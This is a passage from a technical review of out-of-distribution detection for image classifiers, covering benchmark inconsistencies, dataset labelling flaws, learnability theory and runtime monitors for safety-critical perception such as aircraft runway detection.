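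| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.651 | 0.937 | 0.696 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.765 | 0.743 | 0.937 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.927 | 0.923 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance went from worst in this table to best, while the energy score fell almost to chance on far-OOD inputs. ASH had the highest far-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc method in 2023, at 0.957. With the newer weights, ASH-S reached 0.758 and ASH-B 0.300. Different code probably doesn't explain the Mahalanobis result, because the two groups' CIFAR-100 figures for that detector agree to within 0.001.

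*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), an earlier study by Krumpl's group, examined this more systematically with 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best on every network. Training methods that weren't designed for OOD detection can also improve a detector's results. ASH's near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.822 when Zhang and colleagues used a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image.

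### Which family leads in which condition

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the network and its training in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first published in November 2025. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. The three training methods were ordinary classification with an added confidence output, a method that learns confidence by mixing the true label into the prediction, and training with a loss that lets the network abstain. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

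One study compared 22 scores. It used three OOD groups (near, mid and far) instead of two, based on distances between datasets in CLIP's feature space. Its OOD tests compared OOD images only with ID images that the network had classified correctly. It measured performance with risk-coverage curves rather than AUROC. These curves show how the risk from wrongly accepted inputs grows as the detector accepts more inputs.

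To decide which scores were best, they ranked all 22 in each test condition and applied the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Conover's test then compared the scores in pairs. The winners in each condition are a group of scores that the test can't distinguish from the best one:

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on ID images | Probability scores | Probability scores |
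| Near-OOD | Energy, largest logit | No single family |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual length, ViM, pNML |

CTM measures the angle between a feature vector and the mean of its predicted class, and fDBD measures the vector's distance from the boundaries between classes. NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to stored training features. Kernel PCA reconstruction error is a nonlinear counterpart of residual length, and pNML is a likelihood-based score.

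For the transformer, separating the mid-OOD group from the far-OOD group helps distinguish the methods. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, eight methods tied for best when the two groups were merged. When they were separated, one method was best on mid-OOD and two tied for best on far-OOD.

### Why the ranking changes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the pattern through neural collapse, in which features cluster tightly around class means that align with the final layer's weights. On their measure of this alignment, where zero is perfect, the average ranged across datasets from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. When features cluster this way, the class means and boundaries are clear reference points for scores that compare an input with them. The transformer's features keep more variation from pre-training, and scores that check whether an input fits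 the overall pattern of this variation do better.

Networks with similar geometry also tended to have similar method rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. The relationship remained after controlling for classification performance. It is only a correlation, and the design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training, because the convolutional network was not pre-trained.

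They then tried to use geometry alone to predict which detectors would work well. A model fitted on the VGG-13 networks produced a shortlist of detectors for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks, without using any OOD data for them. The shortlist's regret, which is how much worse its best detector does than the best of all 22, was 55% to 80% lower than the regret from using the strongest single detector in every case.

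That comparison is biased toward the shortlists because each contains about eight scores and is judged by its best one, while an engineer would still have to choose among the eight. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer comparison. Their regret was 1.38 to 1.46, compared with 0.50 to 0.93 for the predicted shortlists, so the geometry does help with a closely related network. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones.

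### Where neuron matching has been compared

Neuron activation coverage has the clearest results on shared data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside 20 other detectors on eight ImageNet networks, using a new test set of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes. Coverage had the lowest FPR95 on one network, at 73.3%, while Mahalanobis-type scores were best on six. On the EVA02-L network, coverage was also the best detector for one of 11 older OOD datasets.

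GRAM, a close relative of the box monitor, compares correlations between channels, rather than single neuron values, with the ranges seen in training. In Krumpl and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, it has an AUROC of 0.758 on near-OOD inputs and 0.862 on far-OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues had measured only 0.517 and 0.734 with the same architecture and test sets. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability differed by about 0.001 between the two runs, so the gap probably comes from how GRAM was implemented, which can vary even on a shared benchmark.

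Most other neuron-record methods cannot be compared. The on-off monitor and the box monitors were tested on small datasets with measures other than AUROC, and RangeAD's image test covered only an easy part of ImageNet. Olber and colleagues reported AUROC, but averaged it over the many dataset combinations in their three-dataset protocol. Krumpl and colleagues describe their detector without testing it.

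The closest to a comparable result comes from Yahiaoui and colleagues, whose method counts range violations. With penultimate-layer features from a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, it had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.796, about the same as maximum softmax probability in the newest results. OpenOOD publishes its trained CIFAR networks, so running the missing monitors on them should take little work. Until someone does, there is little support for claims that these monitors match or beat feature-distance methods on ordinary photographs.

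### OOD sets that contain known classes

If 10% of the images in an OOD set actually show ID classes, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images should accept about 95% of those too. Even a perfect detector would then have an FPR95 of about 9.5%, because its correct decisions on those images count as errors. Correct decisions were also counted as errors when object detectors were tested on OOD images that contained people.

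SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, includes images of objects that belong to ImageNet classes. Krumpl and colleagues found examples among the images that PRISM most confidently accepted as in-distribution. One labelled "black olives" shows a pizza, and others show a cruise liner and a hot air balloon, although ImageNet has classes for pizza, ocean liners and balloons. Some of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection on ImageNet therefore comes from labelling errors.

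Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much FPR95 falls when images showing ImageNet classes are removed from OOD datasets. With the best of their 21 detectors on EVA02-L for each of 11 widely used OOD datasets, FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%, with a mean of 22.6%. FPR95 was 12.2% on a combined set of images from the same 11 datasets, after the NINCO team had removed those showing ImageNet classes. The combined set doesn't weight the datasets equally, so removing these images may not account for the whole difference.

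Near-OOD detection remains hard even on cleaned data, though. Two annotators judged each of the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The best detector on EVA02-L still had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already fooled the people who built ImageNet, so the set is harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects would be.

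### Tuning on the outliers later tested

Papers often tune a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. This prevents the detector from memorising individual images, but it can still learn what that dataset looks like. For example, if images of house numbers usually have features close to those of one class, a tuned detector can learn to flag inputs near that class, which works on new house numbers but may fail on other OOD inputs.

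Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They fitted each detector twice, once with images from the OOD dataset used in the test and once with images from the other OOD datasets only. The test images were the same both times. Average AUROC was:

| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
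|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary values | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The first row is a score based on distances to the class means, with no settings to tune. On CIFAR-100, fitting weights for all features appears to raise AUROC from 0.808 to 0.945. On an OOD dataset not used for fitting, the same procedure gives an AUROC of 0.747, which is worse than the untuned score.

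The gap depended more on whether the detector could identify which class an input was close to than on the number of fitted weights, which explains little of it. When Lee and Kang sorted each input's distances to the class means by size, which keeps the values but hides which class each belongs to, the gap shrank on every network.

The results support OpenOOD's tuning rule for simple detectors, since choosing a single constant on the benchmark's validation images did not inflate scores on either in-distribution dataset. The full version of the original Mahalanobis detector, which also learns layer weights, is more at risk of inflated scores.

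### Averages that hide near-OOD results

In Krumpl and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, PRISM has the best overall average AUROC, at 0.866 compared with 0.786 for maximum softmax probability. PRISM does worse than maximum softmax probability on near-OOD inputs, with an AUROC of 0.741 compared with 0.803. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, PRISM has an FPR95 of 89.1%, compared with 79.9% for the softmax score.

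The overall average for CIFAR-100 gives equal weight to near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD, a group that Krumpl and colleagues added. The extreme-OOD images are industrial photographs and microscope images of tissue, and PRISM detects them almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.972. Without this group, PRISM's lead over the softmax score shrinks from 0.081 to 0.022. Krumpl and colleagues publish the result for every dataset, but the overall average alone would make PRISM look like the better choice for a system whose unfamiliar inputs resemble its known classes.

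## Why feature and neuron signals miss unfamiliar inputs

Most feature-based detectors rely on the assumption, described in Fraunhofer's *Is it all a cluster game?*, that unfamiliar images lie far from the clusters of training images. This assumption fails when classification training has removed the details that distinguish a new object from familiar ones. A detector can also miss an object that does change the features if its score gives little weight to the direction of that change.

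### Artefacts that don't look like the object of interest

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in image classifiers, small unfamiliar objects are easier to detect when they look like the part of the image that matters for the task. This is surprising because inputs that resemble the training data are usually harder to detect. The pattern is similar to one in a psychology experiment, where people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

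The main test used networks that classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The training photographs contained no ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and the OOD photographs contained ink or a chart. The average lesion is reddish brown, so red ink resembles it more than green, purple or black ink does. Nearest-neighbour scoring still detected red ink better, with an AUROC of 0.856 compared with 0.701 for the other colours.

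The full study covered 40 detectors, seven benchmarks and three network architectures, with 11,355 images labelled by artefact colour. On the skin images, AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours by an average of 0.071 for detectors that use hidden layers. The average drop was only 0.015 for detectors that use the output or penultimate layer, such as ReAct, ASH, DICE and ViM. These misses matter because the ink also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black.

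Red ink might differ from black ink in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally. The gap remained for most detectors. A test on chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the task matters. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. With these networks, the detector's AUROC was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

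Results from factory images show the same pattern but are less certain. For ink on metal nuts, nearest-neighbour AUROC was 0.710 for similar colours and 0.369 for dissimilar ones, but there were only 16 OOD images.

The proposed explanation is the variance of the training features. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions in feature space that best separate artefacts similar in colour to the lesion from dissimilar ones tend to be those in which the training features vary most, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to shifts in these directions. Nearest-neighbour scoring gives them more weight, but a shifted image can still land close to some training images where those are widely spread. The correlation is moderate, and it doesn't explain why an artefact that matches the lesion should shift the features in a direction that is easier to detect.

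### Two attempted remedies

Anthony and colleagues first tried training with random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. The table shows AUROC on red ink, followed by AUROC on the other colours. CoP is a detector based on principal components:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Light colour changes | Heavy colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.856, 0.701 | 0.901, 0.773 | 0.879, 0.776 |
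| CoP | 0.717, 0.657 | 0.770, 0.703 | 0.796, 0.698 |
| DICE | 0.690, 0.713 | 0.618, 0.716 | 0.581, 0.716 |

The gap narrowed for nearest neighbours and widened for CoP. DICE, which had no such gap initially, got worse at detecting red ink. Heavy changes also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

The second remedy worked better. It finds the five principal components that respond most to artefact colour and removes them from the feature vector:

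$$f_\perp = (I - UU^\top) f$$

where the columns of $U$ are the five components. Anthony and colleagues chose the components using colour charts and tested the result on ink, and the gap narrowed for several hidden-layer detectors. The test still involved a second kind of coloured artefact on the same kind of photograph. An engineer who doesn't know what sort of artefact to expect can't choose the components this way.

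A test on a single layer could also miss the effect, because at some layers the Mahalanobis detector was no better at detecting red ink than purple or black. The study provides little evidence about neuron-record methods. Neuron activation coverage showed only a small gap, but it performed poorly on all the skin tests. Anthony and colleagues also tried it with only one layer and one setting of $\alpha$, although its performance is sensitive to both. They did not test on-off patterns or box monitors.

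Averaging over the image can also hide small objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested seven detectors on eight vision-language models, including a version of CLIP. GL-MCM, the only one of the seven that also examines separate patches of the image, did best on four of the eight models. This suggests that patches contain some evidence that whole-image features lose, though it doesn't show that using patches always helps.

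### Moving towards a cluster without improving the ranking

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show why pulling each new feature vector towards the nearest cluster before scoring it can backfire. The step seems reasonable if familiar images lie close to clusters, because a familiar image should then move easily into its cluster and an unfamiliar one should not.

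Suppose an ID image scores 0.60 and an OOD image scores 0.55, where higher means more familiar. After the pull, they score 0.65 and 0.70. Both images are now closer to a cluster, but the detector wrongly ranks the OOD image as more familiar. AUROC depends only on how ID and OOD images rank against each other, so it can fall even if every score rises.

Wang and Xiao studied this with a model from physics. Stored training features create wells in feature space, and a new feature vector moves towards them like a ball rolling downhill. The score measures the closest the vector gets to any class along its path, so it can't be lower than the score at the start.

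They prove three results about ranking. The first is an exact count. If no two scores are tied, then

$$\Delta \mathrm{AUROC} = P(\text{corrected}) - P(\text{spoiled})$$

where a corrected pair goes from the wrong order to the right one, and a spoiled pair does the reverse. The second result concerns very small changes to the scores. Under some smoothness conditions, AUROC rises only if ID scores rise more than OOD scores, on average, among pairs that were tied before the change. The average over all pairs can point the other way, because most pairs are too far apart for a small change to reorder them.

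The third result rules out a universal improvement. If an adjustment reverses the order of even one pair of inputs, it makes detection worse on some task. For example, if the input that originally scored higher is the only ID input and the other is the only OOD input, the adjustment lowers AUROC from 1 to 0. An adjustment can still help on a particular task.

The problem occurs in real networks. Wang and Xiao pulled each feature vector towards its closest class only, and chose the number of steps using ImageNet. On held-out ImageNet validation data, AUROC rose from 0.718 to 0.729. With the same settings, it fell by 0.014 on CIFAR-10, 0.004 on CIFAR-100 and 0.006 on ImageNet-200, with a drop in all nine runs. In one CIFAR-10 run, the pull corrected 0.57% of pairs but spoiled 2.17%.

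The closest class didn't change in any of the 20,205 paths Wang and Xiao checked on these three datasets, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the pull carried images into the wrong class. They also prove that the combined pull of all classes can move an image away from its closest class, but they found no case of this in their data.

A separate experiment tested the result about tied pairs, using a small push away from the clusters. In 14 of 15 runs, the average relative change among the 5% of pairs with the closest scores had the same sign as the change in AUROC. But AUROC changed by at most 0.0024, and the runs shared many images.

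These experiments used only convolutional networks, and most detectors don't move features along a path. But the pair count applies to any method that changes a score. SCALE, for example, raises the energy score of every input with a positive score, which helps only if it corrects more pairs than it spoils. In Wang and Xiao's tests, how they compared classes mattered far more than moving features did. Using the same distance scale for every class raised AUROC on ImageNet from 0.732 to 0.871 without moving any features.

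### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues object more broadly that neither feature-based nor logit-based scores measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a logit-based score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. They conclude that no adjustment to the score can fix this, because the network may lack the necessary information. For example, their car-and-truck network labelled dogs as trucks.

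A network can be unsure how to label a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, a photograph of a dog beside a cat can leave the network unsure which label to give, although it knows both animals. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with images from ImageNet-OOD, and logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Photographs of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but networks were about as confident on them as on ordinary ImageNet images, and detection was close to chance.

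The Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based detector, fails in two main ways. Some OOD images have features that even a classifier trained on both OOD and ID features can't separate from ID features. Others differ in a few directions, but variation in many irrelevant directions hides the difference. Keeping only the most useful principal components raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across four ImageNet networks.

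However, choosing those components required the OOD images. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and nature photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but they estimate those directions from ID data alone.

### Why better models of the training data may not help

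A natural response is to model the training distribution more accurately, but Li and colleagues argue that this is not enough. The best way to rank inputs is by the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

and ID data reveal only the denominator. Their example has a single feature. ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact model of the ID data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although OOD inputs are common at 2 and very rare at −2. Scoring by this model gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, simply treats larger values as less familiar and gets 0.921.

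Something similar happened in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Gradually replacing the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike made the Gaussian model fit the ID features worse but improved detection. This is unlikely to hold for every network, because the ranking of Mahalanobis-type scores depends heavily on the training weights.

More training data can also make uncertainty about a network's weights less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate this uncertainty, which is often high for such inputs. It shrinks as the training set grows, even though there are just as many unfamiliar objects in the world. In an experiment with three known classes, Li and colleagues found that detection with a Bayesian final layer got worse with more training data, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

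More accurate classifiers aren't always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, average detection performance improved with classification accuracy at first, but declined among the most accurate networks.

Some of the apparent failure comes from OOD sets that contain known classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that correcting this flaw in one benchmark raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

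### Does a useful alarm have to identify the distribution?

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a safety system needs to determine whether a prediction can be trusted, not where the input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that engineers should judge runtime monitors by how well they discard incorrect predictions. A car in light fog may be out-of-distribution, but an alarm does more harm than good if the network labels the car correctly. An alarm is useful when the network mislabels an ordinary, in-distribution pedestrian. By this standard, high uncertainty on a photograph that fits several labels is a reasonable warning.

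An example from Li and colleagues supports the reply. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, it accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs in another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of these pairs correctly, and accepting those is a mistake only if the aim is to identify the dataset they came from.

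*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined" because researchers disagree about its aim. Earlier work tried to detect new classes, while some later work tries to detect failures, including those under covariate shift.

The reply is much weaker for new classes. A classifier with a fixed list of labels is always wrong about an object that isn't on the list, so detecting the new class and detecting the error are the same task. The dog that a car-and-truck network confidently labels as a truck is both out-of-distribution and misclassified, and a confidence score misses it whichever way the monitor is judged. Judging monitors by errors makes some false alarms and missed alarms irrelevant, but it doesn't give the network the information it failed to learn.

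### When detection is learnable

The limits so far concern particular networks and scores. Fang, Li and colleagues asked a more general question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022): can any algorithm learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone? They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own ID distribution, OOD distribution and share of OOD inputs. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled ID examples and no OOD examples. Detection is learnable if, in every situation in the set,

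$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R(h) \right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

where $S$ is the training sample, $A(S)$ is the detector the algorithm produces, $R$ is its expected error during operation and $H$ is the set of detectors it can choose from. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ must be the same for all situations and must shrink to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, with enough data, the algorithm gets as close as we like to the best available detector.

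Without any restriction on the situations, this is impossible. One reason is that ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose a region of the input space contains 10% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, and the detector must accept or flag the whole region:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Error from accepting the region | Error from flagging the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

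It is better to accept the input in the first case and flag it in the second, but the training data look the same in both, so no amount of in-distribution data can be used to tell which case applies.

A network can give different kinds of images similar features even when the images are easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues' three-class network, for example, gave dogs and cats nearly the same features. Any detector that uses only those features will have trouble distinguishing the two.

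Detection can remain impossible even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this under three conditions: the set of available detectors has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), every input is flagged by at least one of them, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. Detection is difficult because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. An input in a gap could be a familiar object that the training set missed or an unfamiliar one, and the data fit both possibilities.

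When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough fully connected network can provably learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. With finitely many inputs, an algorithm could succeed by memorising the training inputs and flagging everything else, but this is useful only if the training set covers nearly everything the system will receive.

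### What the theory leaves possible

A detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs if there is a gap between them and familiar ones. Suppose every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. A detector can then safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example, and with enough examples these accepted regions cover nearly all ID inputs. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds in this setting if the input space is bounded and closed and the known classes are learnable. They treat such a gap as the formal version of far-OOD detection. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs, and whether they can be detected is still an open theoretical question.

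Learning is also possible with a finite number of ID distributions and bounded inputs if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, a single available detector must be almost as good as possible on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) later adapted the theory to the measures that most papers report, and again found that detection is impossible in some settings.

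Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the number of training examples depend on the distribution. This makes detection learnable in more settings:

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size can vary | Learnable with one sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap larger than $\tau$ | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has limited size |
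| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has limited size |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | No |

A convex region has no holes or dents, so any point between two familiar inputs also belongs to it. In several of the learnable settings, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if the training data and the assumptions together imply that it cannot be OOD.

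All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap. The theory treats OOD inputs as random draws from a distribution, but deliberately constructed inputs can also defeat feature and neuron detectors. For a deployed system, the main difficulty is that ID data can't confirm that the gap exists. Engineers have to assume it does or test for it with examples of unfamiliar objects, which may not resemble those the system later encounters.

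## Using the signals as alarms in safety-critical systems

In a car or an aircraft, an OOD score becomes part of a runtime monitor, a component that checks a network during operation and can reject its output. Engineers have to decide what the monitor should catch, where to set its threshold and what the system should do after an alarm.

### Catching wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Joris Guérin and colleagues, defines a network's model scope as the set of inputs on which the network is correct. An ideal monitor accepts every input inside the scope and rejects all others, which even a perfect OOD detector would not do.

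The model scope also has a clearer boundary than the training distribution, because it depends on whether each prediction is correct. People can disagree about whether an image is OOD, as with the CIFAR-10 images that Guérin and his co-authors brightened. One network lost about 13 points of accuracy on those images but still classified more than 80% of them correctly.

They then measured how much a perfect OOD detector would help, which they simulated using the known ID and OOD labels. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Three of the OOD sets contained new classes, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images. Running each pairing on two networks gave 54 tests.

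In tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed a larger share of the errors in tests with altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

An OOD detector could catch a far smaller share of errors in operation than in these tests, because unfamiliar inputs are much rarer there. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If a test has 10,000 images of each, the network makes 10,500 errors and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. If only one image in 10,000 shows a new class, the network makes about 500 errors on familiar images for each one on a new class, so the same detector catches about 0.2% of all errors.

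Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to catch OOD inputs. The box monitor caught the largest share of the errors, but not of the OOD inputs. For the other five detectors, they used the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores. Engineers could not know those thresholds in advance for a deployed system.

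One recommendation is to leave misclassified training images out of the monitor's record, as the original pattern and box monitors do. For a simplified box monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

### Why unfamiliarity still matters

Nobody can map a network's model scope completely, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. Engineers estimate it from labelled data, which contain few examples of rare situations. A monitor that catches most errors in those data may still miss errors on kinds of objects that the data don't include.

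A correct answer is also weaker evidence of reliability when the input is unfamiliar, because a network may label one strange vehicle correctly and mislabel the next. Hodge and colleagues note that an autonomous system can operate safely in unknown situations, but that its developers cannot guarantee this because their safety evidence assumes the intended operating conditions.

The cause of a problem can also determine the right response. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2025 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, suggests that a system could remove noise from a damaged image or switch to a backup sensor. Neither helps with an object from a new class, because the network has no correct label to give. The survey agrees that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, but it recommends testing them separately on every threat that a safety analysis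 identifies, since a monitor may handle one threat well and another badly.

### Separating conditions, inputs and network behaviour

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors by what they examine. Their scheme uses the operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which a system is meant to work:

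| Monitor | What it examines | What it should flag |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Operating conditions, such as position and weather | Use outside the specified conditions |
| OOD monitor | The input, before the network processes it | Inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data |
| Model-scope monitor | The network's hidden layers or outputs | Wrong predictions |

An ODD monitor usually applies explicit rules to data from other sensors, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods. For example, it can use satellite positioning to check whether an aircraft is too far to one side of the runway.

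Under this scheme, most methods called OOD detectors are model-scope monitors. These include the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, box monitors, VOS and SAFE, as well as output-based scores such as maximum softmax probability and the energy score. Dario and colleagues reason that unusual features can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the detector can't distinguish between these causes. Engineers should therefore evaluate such detectors by whether they catch errors.

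A feature distance designed to find new classes may still miss most errors on ordinary images, whatever label it is given. The scheme is more useful for deciding which monitors to combine. For instance, a frozen DINOv2 filter would count as an OOD monitor because it doesn't use the main network's features, so it could still work when those features are misleading.

### The runway study

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used the synthetic images in LARD, a runway dataset that contains both real footage and images from Google Earth Studio. The ODD required clear daylight, a single fully visible runway with markings, and an aircraft position inside a "landing cone". The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, with a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8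 degrees. The ODD also limited the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, were inside the cone. They discarded the rest, trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and used the other 1,458 images, of five different runways, for validation. They split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set.

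The three monitors checked each image in turn:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the limits of the cone. It couldn't check the weather, because the dataset had no weather information.
2. The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flagged the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
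3. The model-scope monitor was a box monitor on the network's logits, built only from correct runway detections.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some of them outside the ODD. A prediction counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A predicted box matched the real one only if their intersection over union was at least 0.7.

Three numbers describe each monitor. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the prediction. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts it. Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects it. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 20.2%. (The study also reports that the network found only 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, this implies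 errors on at least 21.9% of images, so the two figures may come from different settings.)

The last two columns follow from the published results:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
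| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| OOD and model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the network's errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than random rejection, while the model-scope monitor was clearly better. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 28% to 41% and left the error rate on accepted images about the same.

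Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain of 9.7% is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%. Three monitors with unrelated decisions would have achieved about 10.2%, so the results show that the monitors overlap little, but not that they work especially well together.

Even if the network does almost as well outside the ODD, the ODD monitor may be worth having because it keeps the system within the conditions for which engineers have evidence.

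### Corrupted runway images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five types of corruption to the test images at three strengths each, which gave 15 versions of every image. The ODD monitor played no part because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The table shows the mildest and strongest versions:

| Corruption | Network errors | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | Model-scope: residual hazard | Model-scope: availability cost |
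|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, mild | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 8.2% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
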